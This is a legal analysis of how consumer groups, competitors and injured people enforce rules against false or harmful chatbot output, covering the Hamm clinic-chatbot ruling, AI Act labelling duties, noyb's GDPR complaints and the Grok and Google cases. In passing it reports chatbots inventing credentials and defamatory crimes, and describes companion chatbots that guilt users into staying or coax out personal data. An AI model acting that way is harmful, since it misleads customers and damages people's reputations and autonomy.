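- Aesthetify said nobody could tell whether the question, the training data, missing safeguards or a combination of these had caused the errors. The court held that a company can't avoid responsibility because its tool is opaque.
- It said a contractor, Curia Consulting, had built the chatbot and trained it only on the clinic's own texts, which contained no false titles. Under the UWG, a company answers for contractors it uses in its business, and correct source material does not excuse a false answer.
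- It argued that it had breached no duty to monitor the chatbot, because it could not have foreseen the errors. The court explained that such duties concern breaches by third parties, such as sellers on an online marketplace. A chatbot is not a third party.
- It cited a 2013 ruling on the suggestions that a search engine adds to users' queries. The court answered that this ruling concerned a form of liability that no longer applies in unfair competition cases.
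- It claimed that customers know chatbots make mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles on the website. The court found no evidence of such general caution. It thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a human's, and doubted that Aesthetify would have used a chatbot if its customers distrusted them.

### Liability for every answer, or only for careless ones?

The court also gave an alternative reason, in case a higher court disagrees with its main one. Even if Aesthetify were liable only for carelessness, it should have prevented these answers. People considering cosmetic treatment want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, so the company should have expected the question and the risk that the chatbot would invent an answer. Health businesses also have to meet especially strict standards, and the later repair showed that the company could easily have fixed the problem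 before launch.

The two reasons could lead to different results if a customer asked an odd question about parking and the chatbot invented a free taxi service. Under the main reasoning, the clinic would be responsible because it runs the chatbot, but under the alternative it might escape liability because few careful companies would have tested that question. The court also left open whether a company is liable for false answers that users provoke with leading questions. The three questions put to Aesthetify's chatbot were neutral.

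The law firm Härting notes that companies setting up an AI assistant can hardly foresee every answer it will give, and will often learn of a breach only from the faulty output. The concern is reasonable, but strict responsibility is easier to defend when the first sanction is mild, and Aesthetify first faced a demand for €260 and a promise. The fine under the injunction also requires fault, so a company that had taken careful precautions could still defend itself if its chatbot produced another false title.

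Because the first sanction is mild, the procedure gives companies a much stronger reason to repair an error after a complaint than to look for it before launch. If one in ten clinics with a faulty chatbot receives a letter, skipping the tests costs a clinic €26 on average, plus a tenth of what it would pay its own lawyer. That may be less than the cost of an hour's testing.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the judgment with the Air Canada decision and presents both as signs that judges will treat chatbot statements like any other content on a company's website. The remedies differed, though. Moffatt received money but no order to correct the chatbot, while the German association obtained an order but no compensation for anyone who had booked a treatment.

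The Hamm ruling was not yet final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). The judges had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the case raised new questions about responsibility for AI answers. By early December no ruling on the appeal had appeared, and in late November *KI-Chatbots* (2026), an article for insurance brokers, still relied on the Hamm judgment. Verbraucherzentrale NRW had won a similar case in Hamm about before-and-after pictures of cosmetic surgery, and the Federal Court has already heard the appeal in that case.

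### What EU law adds

The Representative Actions Directive of 2020 requires every EU country to let qualified entities sue on behalf of consumers, to stop unlawful practices and to win redress. BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, calls it a breakthrough, because few consumers go to court alone when they expect a long and risky case. Bulgaria and Spain had not written the directive into national law by October 2025, almost three years after the deadline.

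Member states decide which organisations qualify. For lawsuits in another EU country, the directive requires every organisation to be non-profit and independent of business interests, and to have worked publicly on consumer protection for at least a year. BEUC and several of its members have this status.

The directive covers breaches of the EU laws listed in its annex, and Article 110 of the AI Act added the Act to that list. A qualified entity can therefore go to court without first persuading a market surveillance authority to act, for example if a shop's chatbot hides that it is an AI.

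An action to stop a practice is much simpler than an action for redress. The organisation doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money or that the company was at fault, and individual consumers don't have to join. In Aesthetify's case, three of the chatbot's answers were enough.

An action for redress can lead to compensation, a refund, a price reduction or the end of a contract, but the organisation has to connect the breach with people's losses. Suppose 2,000 patients booked treatments at a clinic after using its chatbot. Perhaps 300 had asked about specialist titles, and some of those would have booked anyway. The clinic may be the only party with the chat logs needed to work this out. Courts can order a defendant to disclose such evidence under the directive, but that helps only if the logs still exist. In Germany, consumers must also register to benefit from a redress action, and many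 won't do so for a small sum.

BEUC also says the EU's rules on cross-border disputes are an obstacle, because legislators did not design them for group actions. If a Belgian organisation sues an Irish provider on behalf of customers in five countries, the court may have to apply several national laws to the same chatbot's answers. An organisation that only wants the chatbot to stop making a false claim in its own country avoids much of this problem.

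### Against the large AI companies

Verbraucherzentrale NRW had lost a much bigger case a year before its victory in Hamm. On 12 May 2025 it applied for an interim injunction, which can stop a practice before a full trial, to keep Meta from training AI models on users' public posts. Ireland's data protection authority had delayed the same plan in 2024. Meta let users object but did not ask for their consent. PwC's *Verwendung personenbezogener Daten zum KI-Training verstößt laut OLG Köln nicht gegen DMA* explains that the association relied on the GDPR and on a rule in the Digital Markets Act that bars the largest platforms from combining personal data across their services without specific consent.

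The Higher Regional Court of Cologne rejected the application on 23 May, after 11 days. It found no breach of either law in the summary examination that such proceedings allow. Meta began using the posts on 27 May, according to Mondaq's *Use of personal data for AI training does not violate DMA*.

The association acted quickly enough to get a decision before the training began, but its case was much harder to prove than the one against Aesthetify. In that case, nobody disputed that Dr Rick and Dr Nick lacked the titles, whereas whether Meta needed consent depended on how judges interpreted two complicated laws and weighed users' interests against the company's. Even a win would not have set a standard for what Meta's models may output, because the case concerned only the data used to train them.

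The vzbv was more successful against Snap, whose messaging app Snapchat includes My AI, a chatbot based on ChatGPT. On 17 September 2026 the Cologne Regional Court prohibited Snap from using personal data from chats with My AI for advertising in the way the chatbot's opening notice described, because Snap had no legal basis for doing so. Snap must also stop pre-ticking consent boxes for advertising and preselecting alcohol and gambling as advertising topics for minors. As in Hamm, each breach can cost up to €250,000. *Landgericht Köln* (Hesse, 2026) reported in October that the ruling was not yet final.

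The vzbv also criticised the chatbot's behaviour because the association believes that My AI deliberately encourages users to share personal data, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Snapchat darf KI-Chatdaten nicht einfach für Werbung nutzen* (2026). But the order only restricts what Snap does with the data. My AI may still encourage users, including 14-year-olds, to confide in it, provided that Snap doesn't unlawfully use what they say for advertising.

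The ruling could also affect ordinary customer service chatbots. According to Föhlisch's *LG Köln*, the court required explicit consent to process sensitive data even if users volunteer it. A lawyer argues in Löffel Abrar's *Art. 9 DSGVO und KI-Chatbots* that the judges may have read too much into an earlier decision of the EU's Court of Justice, which settled when data count as sensitive but not necessarily when a company collects them. Under the Cologne court's approach, a company could face the same obligations when a customer mentions an illness in a contact form or support email. The objection is strong for a shop that never asked about anyone's health, but much weaker for Snap, whose chatbot invites personal conversations and which gave notice that it might use them to personalise advertising.

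In November 2026, two more Verbraucherzentralen acted against AI providers. Brandenburg's sued OpenAI's Irish company over its cancellation process for ChatGPT subscriptions and a clause on price increases (RETAIL-NEWS, *Verbraucherzentrale verklagt OpenAI wegen Kündigung von ChatGPT-Abos*, 2026). The association considers the process needlessly complicated and says it does not meet the legal requirements for a cancellation button (Hesse, *Verbraucherzentrale verklagt OpenAI wegen ChatGPT-Abos*, 2026).

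The Verbraucherzentrale in Lower Saxony sent warning letters to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to *Abmahnungen für Anthropic und OpenAI* (Cornelißen, 2026), it objected that Anthropic's German website showed prices without tax and said the company could change them at its discretion. Its complaint to OpenAI concerned planned changes to usage limits. Three days after the association announced the letters, both contested statements were still on Anthropic's price page. No court had ruled on the complaints.

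| Association | Company | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbraucherzentrale NRW | Aesthetify | False answers from a chatbot | Injunction, appeal allowed |
| Verbraucherzentrale NRW | Meta | AI training on public posts | Interim injunction refused |
| vzbv | Snap | Data from chats, advertising settings | Injunction, not final in October 2026 |
| Verbraucherzentrale Brandenburg | OpenAI | Cancellation and price clause | Lawsuit filed |
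| Verbraucherzentrale in Lower Saxony | Anthropic and OpenAI | Prices, contract changes and usage limits | Warning letters sent |

Of the five cases, only the one against Aesthetify was about what an AI system told people. The others concerned data, advertising or subscriptions, which the associations know well from disputes with phone companies and online shops. An association can check a price page in a minute, and everyone sees the same page. None of the cases is based on the AI Act.

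### Complaints through BEUC

BEUC and its members can also ask public authorities to act. In 2016 BEUC and its Norwegian member complained about Cayla, an internet-connected doll that answered children's questions and praised Disney films. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur banned the doll in early 2017 because it could be used as a hidden listening device. The ban did not settle whether a talking toy may advertise films to children.

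In 2023 BEUC called on European and national authorities to investigate ChatGPT, and later that year its members demanded investigations into generative AI more broadly. These appeals drew attention to the risks, but no consumer authority is known to have ruled against a provider as a result. Italy's order against ChatGPT in spring 2023 was not a response to them.

An earlier campaign outside AI suggests what such a complaint could achieve. In June 2023 BEUC and 23 member organisations complained about airlines' environmental claims. National consumer authorities investigated for a year and a half, and 21 large airlines promised to stop making misleading claims. Before that promise, BEUC had found in June 2025 that greenwashing was still widespread despite some improvements.

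A similar complaint about chatbots could lead to promises from a whole industry, whereas the injunction against Aesthetify binds one clinic. But public authorities would have to be willing to act, and BEUC itself says they often have tight budgets and few staff. By contrast, a German association that sends a warning letter can decide for itself whether to go to court.

### Where the procedure works

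The warning letter works best against a local deployer whose chatbot makes a specific, false claim about the deployer's own business. The proof is short, the company can usually correct the error quickly, and a lawsuit costs it far more than signing the undertaking. Airlines, clinics, banks and shops all fit this description. If Air Canada's chatbot had promised the refund to customers in Germany, an association could probably have obtained an injunction against the promise without waiting for a passenger to sue.

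Suppliers are harder to act against than clinics. If Curia Consulting had supplied the same chatbot to 40 clinics, an association would have to write to each of the other 39 or try to act against Curia itself. The Hamm reasoning would help less in that case, because it rests on the clinic's use of the chatbot to attract its own customers.

The same limit may protect the provider of a general chatbot. The title that Aesthetify's chatbot invented promoted Aesthetify's own treatments. If ChatGPT invents the same title for a clinic unconnected with OpenAI, an association would have to show how the false answer promotes OpenAI's business or somebody else's. It could argue that answering questions is the service OpenAI sells, but no court in the cases described here has settled this point.

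Foreign companies also have more ways to delay a case. Snap Group Limited, the London company the vzbv sued, argued that only its American parent collected the data. The vzbv's list of claims, *Anlage zur Klage gegen Snap Group Limited* (2024), dates from March 2024, so the first ruling took about two and a half years, roughly twice as long as the whole dispute with Aesthetify. The vzbv can recover €242.99 for its warning letter, slightly less than the association in Hamm received, although Snap is a much larger opponent. A European branch makes an association's work easier. The letters from Lower Saxony went to the European branches of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Gerke's *KI-Abonnements auf dem juristischen Prüfstand*.

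A false answer is harder to prove when only some users receive it. Aesthetify's chatbot gave three false answers to three questions, and the company admitted them. If a chatbot gives a false answer only once in 20 attempts, a tester who asks once will miss the error 95% of the time. The tester would need 59 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Repeating a short question about doctors' titles that often is still easy, and a consumer organisation that tests products could automate it. Testing is far more difficult for a companion chatbot that starts to pressure a user after three months of intimate conversation, because no tester can easily recreate that relationship.

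Consumer associations have the most difficulty stopping harm that involves no false statement. In *Endurteil v. 04.02.2026* (2026), OLG Bamberg dismissed a suit that an association had brought as a qualified entity over a discount campaign with a countdown, and the association had to pay the costs. This was despite the court accepting, according to the published summary, that time pressure and appeals to guilt can impair free decisions under the EU's Digital Services Act. A companion chatbot that begs users not to leave may rely on guilt in much the same way. To stop it, an association would have to persuade judges that the pressure had gone too far, which it could not do by comparing an answer with a doctor's certificate.

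## Do competitors police each other's AI systems?

Germany's unfair competition law lets both consumer associations and competitors send a company a warning letter and seek an injunction against it. Competitors often know the product better than the associations do and can afford a longer lawsuit. German companies have long used this right against each other's advertising and, more recently, against data protection breaches. But no AI provider is known to have obtained an injunction over what a rival's system tells people.

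### Why a rival may enforce a rule that protects somebody else

If two clinics in the same town offer Botox and one clinic's chatbot invents specialist titles, the other may lose patients. Germany's Unfair Competition Act (UWG) bans misleading practices and lets the second clinic sue. Section 3a extends this right to breaches of other laws. It covers rules "intended, inter alia, to regulate market conduct in the interest of market players", in the English text of the Court of Justice of the European Union's *ND v DR* (2024). The breach must also be capable of appreciably harming consumers, competitors or others in the market.

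Section 3a lets firms sue a rival that breaks a rule on how firms deal with customers, such as a shop that hides its delivery charges. They cannot use it to sue a delivery firm for ignoring speed limits, even though speeding gives that firm an advantage over slower rivals, because speed limits protect people on the road and do not regulate dealings with customers.

The claimant must compete with the defendant for business, and its trade must be more than negligible or occasional. *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Gesetzes zur Stärkung des fairen Wettbewerbs*, a statement to the German parliament by the lawyer Jaschinski, lists the available claims as an injunction, information and damages. To get damages, the honest clinic would have to prove fault and show which patients it lost because of the chatbot, so rivals mostly ask for injunctions.

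A request for an injunction has to be precise. The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) does not normally accept one that only repeats the words of a statute, because the defendant would not know what to stop doing. A rival could ask a court to forbid a clinic's chatbot from calling Dr Rick a specialist. But a request to stop a companion chatbot from "manipulating users" would probably fail, so the rival would have to describe the behaviour, such as messages that beg users to stay after they have said goodbye.

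### Seven years over an order form

For years it was unclear whether rivals could use section 3a to enforce the GDPR. The GDPR's own chapter on remedies mentions authorities, affected people and non-profit organisations but not competitors. The Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Abbau datenschutzrechtlichen Gold-Platings im Wettbewerbsrecht* (2025), a bill from the chamber that represents Germany's state governments, lists some of the conflicting rulings. A court in Bochum rejected rivals' claims in August 2018, the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg allowed them that October, and a court in Stuttgart rejected them in May 2019.

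A case between two pharmacists settled the question. One, the owner of the Lindenapotheke, had been selling pharmacy-only medicines through Amazon since 2017. Customers had to enter their name, address and details of the medicine, but nobody asked for their explicit consent to the use of health data. The other pharmacist sued to stop the sales until customers could give that consent. He won in March 2018 and again on appeal in November 2019. In January 2023 the Federal Court of Justice referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

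The EU court ruled on 4 October 2024 that the GDPR does not prevent member states from letting competitors sue. Nothing in the GDPR's chapter on remedies excludes such suits, and several of its articles apply "without prejudice" to other remedies. The judges also noted that access to personal data has become important to competition between digital companies. They rejected a concern raised by the Federal Court of Justice that civil courts might encroach on the authorities' work and interpret the GDPR differently. The EU court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024), adds that rivals' suits could prevent many breaches.

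On 27 March 2025, almost seven years after the first ruling, the pharmacist won. The Bundesgerichtshof held in *Arzneimittelbestelldaten II* (2025) that the requirement of explicit consent for health data is a market-conduct rule, and that the seller was responsible even though the orders went through Amazon's platform. This matches the Hamm court's view that a clinic is responsible for a chatbot built by a contractor. A parallel judgment, the Bundesgerichtshof's *Arzneimittelbestelldaten III* (2025), also concerned medicines sold through Amazon.

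In a third case decided that day, the court also treated the GDPR's duty to inform users as a market-conduct rule. According to Heuking (2025), a German law firm, the judges stressed that personal data is a "currency" in online business, so customers need the information to make a sound decision.

Rivals had brought cases over breaches they could see from outside. The pharmacist could read Amazon's order form, and the dispute in Bochum was about an incomplete privacy notice on a trader's website. None of these cases was about the accuracy principle, and a competitor has little reason to check whether a rival's system has produced damaging falsehoods about a teacher in Graz.

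### Letters sent for the fee

The sender of a lawful warning letter is entitled to recover its cost, and some lawyers and traders made a business of sending them. The German chambers of commerce complained in DIHK's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung des Wettbewerbs* (July 2019) that disreputable senders were using warning letters to make money and that small online traders suffered most. For a long time, most of these senders had been supposed competitors. The chambers still considered warning letters a very good way to end breaches quickly.

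Sending claims in bulk could be profitable. A sender that claimed €250 from each of 1,000 shops would collect €62,500 without going to court if one in four paid. If a shop signed an undertaking and later breached it, the sender could also collect a penalty.

Germany's parliament responded with a law to strengthen fair competition, most of which came into force on 2 December 2020. Its main changes were:

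- Rivals can no longer claim the cost of a warning letter over missing information or labels online. The same applies to data protection breaches by companies with fewer than 250 employees.
- When a rival sends a first warning over such a breach to a company with fewer than 100 employees, it cannot demand a promise to pay a penalty.
- Only genuine traders can sue. Alexander (2020), in *Gesetz zur Stärkung des fairen Wettbewerbs*, describes the requirement of more than negligible and occasional trade as one of the reform's innovations.
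- The law lists signs of abuse, which according to the Universität Mainz's *Skript UWG 2025* (2025) include profit as the dominant motive, an inflated value in dispute and excessive penalties. As Taylor Wessing (2021) explains, these signs create a presumption of abuse that the sender can rebut.
- Claimants lost much of their freedom to choose a court. Before the reform, as the law firm Sonntag & Partner (2021) notes, they could use the "flying" place of jurisdiction, which for an online breach could mean almost any court in Germany.

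In July 2025 the Bundesrat proposed going further by removing data protection from section 3a altogether. It argued that competitors, unlike authorities, need not act in the public interest or consider whether action is proportionate, and can use lawsuits strategically. Its bill still described the EU court's answer as pending, although the court had ruled nine months earlier. The federal government rejected the proposal that August because it thought the 2020 reform had already limited the financial incentive.

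The bill's main example of abuse is a wave of letters over Google Fonts, a service that supplies typefaces to websites. Senders used software to find sites that passed visitors' IP addresses to Google, then demanded money in bulk. The example is a poor argument against enforcement by rivals, because the best-known letters came from people who claimed compensation as visitors to the sites. But it shows how easy mass enforcement becomes once software can detect a breach. The same could happen with AI systems, since software can open thousands of chat windows.

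### Which parts of the AI Act could rivals use?

The AI Act does not say whether competitors may sue over breaches. In *Who Must Label and What Risks Are at Stake* (2026), Heuking argues that the transparency duties in Article 50 are probably market-conduct rules. They protect customers from deception, and they protect a company that labels its AI-generated advertising from a competitor that omits the label to look more authentic.

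The GDPR cases strengthen this argument. Article 85 of the AI Act, on complaints, also leaves other remedies intact. If a rule requiring a privacy notice regulates market conduct, it is hard to see why a rule requiring notice that the salesperson is a machine would not.

There are serious arguments against letting competitors enforce the AI Act in court. The Act gives supervision to specialised authorities, which can allow a company a reasonable period to comply, while a rival can ask for an immediate injunction. Providers of the largest chatbots could argue that such suits undermine the AI Office's exclusive competence. The EU court rejected a similar objection about the GDPR, but the AI Act is closer to product safety law, and its technical requirements are harder for a civil court to judge.

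Sierek thinks that several of the Act's articles may require private claims for damages, including those on banned practices, transparency and general-purpose models. That does not mean everyone affected should have one. In his main example, a provider gives poor instructions for a high-risk system. He would let the company that bought the system claim under its contract, but not an unlimited number of third parties. For a rival, the answer probably depends on the individual duty:

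| Duty under the AI Act | Can a rival probably enforce it? | Proof of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI | Yes | Open the chat |
| Label deepfakes | Yes | Look at the advertisement |
| Mark synthetic content in machine-readable form | Quite possibly | Check the file with software |
| Refrain from harmful manipulation | Possibly | Show the technique, its effect and significant harm |
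| Keep technical documentation for authorities | Probably not | Internal files |

The breaches that are easiest to prove also attract opportunists. Heuking's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026) warns that competitors could send mass letters over missing labels, because anyone can spot a missing label online, many small businesses use AI images and it is unclear exactly what counts as a deepfake. The danger looks smaller than the firm suggests. Competitors cannot recover the cost of letters about missing information or labels online, and the wording of that ban also covers Article 50, so a rival who sent 1,000 letters would have to pay for all of them. The rival could still threaten to sue, since the ban does not extend to court costs. A company that receives an unjustified letter can claim its defence costs from the sender.

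A German court grants an injunction against repetition only if the conduct was unlawful both when it happened and when the court decides. An advertisement with an unlabelled deepfake published in June 2026 did not breach Article 50 at the time, because the duty began on 2 August. But if the advertisement is still online, Heuking considers it plausible that the breach continues every day, in which case companies would have to search their archives for unlabelled deepfakes.

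As of early December 2026, no German court is known to have decided whether Article 50 falls under section 3a. Warning letters may already have been sent, but they become public only if a party mentions them or the dispute reaches a court.

### An association paid for by business

Companies that don't want to sue a rival can turn to the Wettbewerbszentrale, Germany's largest association for enforcing unfair competition law. Its members include more than 1,000 companies and more than 700 business associations and chambers. Unlike a competitor, it can charge the recipient for a warning letter about a missing label.

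In *Kennzeichnung KI-generierter Inhalte*, a guide from July 2026, the Wettbewerbszentrale takes the view that breaches of the AI Act can also be unfair competition. It recommends reading "deepfake" broadly. On that reading, a realistic AI picture of a woman on a beach should carry a label if it advertises swimwear, even if the woman does not exist. A picture of a London clock tower in a hooded sweater does not need one, because nobody would believe it is real.

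The guide advises against describing chatbots as "supported by AI". Human staff also use AI, so the phrase doesn't tell customers they are talking to a machine. If a company buys a chatbot, gives it a name of its own and puts it on its website, the guide holds that company responsible for the notice.

The guide also covers "AI washing", which means advertising a product as AI when it isn't. This breaks the ordinary ban on misleading advertising, so a rival can challenge it without relying on the AI Act. The association's example is an Indian company that allegedly used 700 people to do the work of its chatbot, Natasha.

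In July 2020 the Wettbewerbszentrale won a case against Tesla in the Munich Regional Court over the word "Autopilot" and other advertising that suggested the cars could drive themselves. The first-instance ruling did not require Tesla to change how the software drove.

The guide leaves open which AI cases the association would pursue. Many businesses now use chatbots and AI images, so a strict campaign over labels could lead to action against the association's own members. Still, members who label their content properly have a reason to want the rules enforced, and the guide gives the others fair warning.

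It also lists five German cases since 2025 about what AI systems produced, including the Hamm judgment on Dr Rick and Dr Nick. In another, a Munich court held Google liable because its AI overview falsely attributed fraudulent business models to a company. A Berlin court found no trademark liability when the overview quoted other websites saying that cheap perfumes smell like famous brands. None of the five cases was between two AI providers.

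### Why American rivals sue over advertisements

In the United States, the main tool for rivals is the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law of 1946. Section 43(a) lets a company sue over false or misleading statements of fact in commercial advertising. The company must show that the statement can deceive a substantial part of the audience, matters to their buying decisions and harms its own sales or reputation. Courts can order the advertiser to stop, and can award the company the advertiser's profits and up to three times the damages. Deceived consumers cannot sue under this provision, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Lexmark v. Static Control* in 2014.

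Competitors are well placed to challenge exact claims about a model. If a provider advertises that "independent tests prove" its assistant makes 80% fewer medical errors than a competitor's, the competitor can challenge the claim by proving that the tests do not support it. It does not have to prove that its own assistant is better. AI companies make many such comparisons using benchmark scores, and a rival's engineers can repeat the benchmark within days.

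Vague claims are much safer for the advertiser because American courts treat a boast such as "the most helpful assistant" as puffery, which no reasonable buyer takes as fact. Technical reports may also have some protection. In *ONY v. Cornerstone* (2013), a federal appeals court held that a company could not sue over contested conclusions in a scientific article just because it thought they were wrong. A provider could argue that the same rule covers its safety report, though a report written to win customers looks more like advertising than a journal article does.

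The Lanham Act is much less useful against a chatbot's own answers. Courts generally treat a message as advertising under the Act only if a company spreads it widely enough among potential buyers. One private answer to one customer hardly meets that test. If a provider's assistant regularly told shoppers that a rival's product was unsafe, the rival would have a better argument, but it would need evidence from many conversations.

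Publishers have found another way to use the Lanham Act against AI output. In October 2024 the publishers of the Wall Street Journal and the New York Post sued Perplexity, an AI search company, partly for allegedly attributing invented text to their newspapers. They argue that this misuses their trademarks by misleading readers about the text's source. In November 2025 a federal judge in New York let similar claims by other publishers against the AI company Cohere proceed. This argument concerns a system's output, but it only helps if the system puts a false statement under somebody's brand, so a publisher cannot use it to stop bad medical advice that carries no newspaper's name.

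The Lanham Act has no equivalent of section 3a, so a rival cannot sue under it merely because a company broke a chatbot law. California's Unfair Competition Law comes closer because it lets private parties sue over unlawful business practices. But they must have lost money or property, and they can obtain an injunction or restitution, not damages.

The large AI companies sue each other over matters other than how their AI systems behave. In August 2025 Elon Musk's companies X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI, alleging that they suppressed competition, and a month later xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. No court is known to have decided whether an AI developer misled customers about how safe or accurate its model was.

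### What holds rivals back

AI companies have the knowledge and money to test each other's products thoroughly. But every large language model sometimes makes things up, so a provider that sues a competitor over false answers invites the competitor to test the provider's model in return. Winning may also set a precedent that exposes the provider to the same claim, for example if the court holds the competitor liable for every false answer.

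A competitor that sues a provider pays for the lawsuit but shares the benefits of winning with the rest of the market. Suppose a judgment makes 100,000 customers leave a provider, and each brings €50 in profit to the rival they join. The rivals together gain €5 million, but one that attracts a tenth of these customers gains only €500,000, so it would lose money on a lawsuit that costs it €1 million. An association such as the Wettbewerbszentrale can solve this problem by sharing the cost among its members, if they want the case brought.

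The calculation looks better for a local company with one main competitor. The honest clinic in the Botox example may win back most of the patients it lost, it can prove the false title with a screenshot, and it may not have a chatbot that its rival could attack in return. Rivals are therefore more likely to correct deployers than to correct the providers of the underlying models.

Some misbehaviour also makes a product more attractive. If a companion chatbot flatters its users into staying for hours, a competitor that loses business has a motive to sue. It may also copy the technique, which is cheaper than suing and brings in customers sooner.

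## What do campaign groups and injured people achieve in court?

Competitors sue to protect their sales, so they are unlikely to help a man whom a chatbot has called a murderer, or parents whose child died after months of conversations with a chatbot. These people need a campaign group to complain for them, or they have to go to court themselves. German courts have issued orders within months requiring AI companies to stop making specific false claims. American families have obtained settlements, and companies changed their products while the lawsuits were running. GDPR complaints about invented personal facts have taken much longer.

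### Complaining on someone else's behalf

Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation that works on data protection to complain to an authority on their behalf. The organisation can also sue the company, or an authority that fails to act, in their name. Member states may allow such organisations to act without anyone's authorisation.

The Austrian group noyb has used this route twice against OpenAI over false statements. Its first complaint, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. Its second, filed on 20 March 2025 with Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, concerned a Norwegian named Arve Hjalmar Holmen. When Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself, it answered that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this was true, but noyb's *Annual Report 2025*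 (2026) notes that the story contained the correct number and gender of his children and the name of his home town.

Both complaints rely on the GDPR's accuracy principle. OpenAI responded to the first by arguing that it could not correct the date of birth and could only block data in response to certain prompts. The technical reason is that, unlike a customer database, a language model has no date-of-birth field that an employee can overwrite. It consists of billions of numbers that together make some words more likely to follow others, and no single number holds the date. A block adds a filter around the model, but the model itself remains just as likely to produce the wrong answer.

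noyb objects that the false information therefore remains in the system. It wants Datatilsynet to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on selected examples. Fine-tuning could make the murder story less likely, but nobody could guarantee that the model would never produce it again.

Whether a filter satisfies the law depends partly on whether the model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model does not, so people's rights apply to the system's inputs and outputs. On that view, reliably blocking a false answer might be enough. If the model does contain personal data, as noyb believes, OpenAI has to deal with the model too. A good filter could stop anyone from reading the story again, which matters most for Holmen. But a filter that depends on certain prompts can miss a differently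 worded question, and it does nothing for people who haven't complained.

OpenAI replied in 2025 that the Norwegian complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, which it had since improved by adding web search. noyb acknowledged that ChatGPT no longer called Holmen a murderer once it could search the web for him. ChatGPT's answer had changed before any authority ruled on the complaint, and OpenAI presumably had commercial reasons to add web search regardless of the complaint.

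Datatilsynet passed the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead authority for OpenAI. The case was still pending when noyb published its report in August 2026, 17 months after the complaint. No decision on the Austrian complaint is known either.

Another of noyb's complaints got a quicker response. Whitebridge AI, a Lithuanian company, sells "reputation reports" on private individuals, which combine data from social networks with AI-generated content such as alleged personality traits. In September 2025 noyb asked Lithuania's authority to make the company correct false data about the complainants. The authority decided that many other people could be affected and opened its own investigation. It then stopped examining the complaint, as Lithuanian law requires in such cases. The investigation could help more people than the complaint would have, but the complainants must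 now wait for its outcome before they can appeal.

### Suing the regulator

noyb's older cases give an idea of how long Holmen may have to wait:

| Case | Started | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Schrems's lawsuit against Meta for a full copy of his data | 2014 | Austria's Supreme Court ordered full access | 11 years |
| YouTube, access to personal data | January 2019 | Austrian authority ordered access | More than 6 years |
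| Vanity Fair's French website, cookies without consent | December 2019 | Fine of €750,000 | Almost 6 years |
| Google, advertising emails in Gmail | 2022 or earlier | Fine of €325 million | More than 3 years |
| KSV1870, automated credit scoring | August 2024 | Ban on scoring the complainant without consent | Under 17 months |

These successes come from a single annual report, so we can't tell from them how often noyb wins. They suggest that going straight to court is not always faster, even though, as noyb points out, a direct lawsuit avoids the slow cooperation between national authorities. Schrems, noyb's founder, had to go to Austria's Supreme Court three times and to the EU's Court of Justice twice.

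Noyb also supports lawsuits against the authorities themselves. In August 2021 it complained about two German news sites that made readers choose between tracking and a paid subscription. Almost four years later, the authorities in Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia had still not ruled on the complaints, although the latter had explained in a 12-page decision that it could not rule yet. The complainant sued both authorities. In a separate case, noyb sued Hamburg's authority for failing to act against PimEyes, a search engine for faces.

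Such lawsuits can force a decision, but they also add proceedings to a case that is already late. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, noyb filed a complaint against Facebook. In 2022 the European Data Protection Board told Ireland's Data Protection Commission to also investigate Facebook's use of sensitive data. The Commission sued the Board instead, and lost in January 2025.

noyb had 460 pending cases at the end of 2025, with about 20 staff and expenses of €1.28 million for the year. Its legal team had ten members, so there were 46 open cases for each of them. It chooses cases that affect many people and that it expects to win, because it depends on donations. Most people whom a chatbot defames will therefore not have noyb on their side, however good their case is.

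### Suing over what an AI said about you

A company or association can't use the GDPR's accuracy principle to defend its own name, because the regulation protects only individuals. But German law lets organisations sue over false statements that damage their reputation, and two have used it successfully against AI systems.

Campact is a German campaign organisation funded by private donations. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, claimed in a post on X that taxpayers funded Campact. On 23 September 2025 the Regional Court of Hamburg prohibited xAI from spreading the claim through Grok's account. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* summarises the reasoning. The judges treated the post as defamatory, so xAI had to prove that it was true, but xAI submitted nothing on this. It made no difference to the court that an AI had written the post. Grok had described its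 statements as based on facts, which in the court's view gives users even more reason to believe them. The court held xAI responsible because it ran the account and had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it there.

heise's *LG Hamburg* reports that a journalist tested Grok after the order and got the correct answer, that taxes don't fund Campact. One correct answer doesn't prove that the error was permanently fixed, since Grok may have made it only some of the time.

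The order was only an interim injunction, and there is no known final judgment between Campact and xAI. *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, describes a Hamburg ruling that operators are liable for publicly accessible falsehoods. The entry gives no date for the ruling, so it may describe the September 2025 order.

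The second case, decided by LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, produced a much more detailed judgment. In January 2026 someone searched Google for a Munich publisher's online shop plus the German word for "scam", which autocomplete had suggested. The AI overview above the search results began with "Yes". It described subscription traps, unanswered letters and frequent name changes, and advised readers not to pay unjustified bills. It also linked the publisher to unrelated companies.

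The publisher and its subsidiary sent Google a warning letter on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the email address they had used and referred them to an online form. They filled in the form, but a search on 10 February still produced a similar overview. Google asked for more information on 24 February. The court ruled on 28 May, less than four months after the letter.

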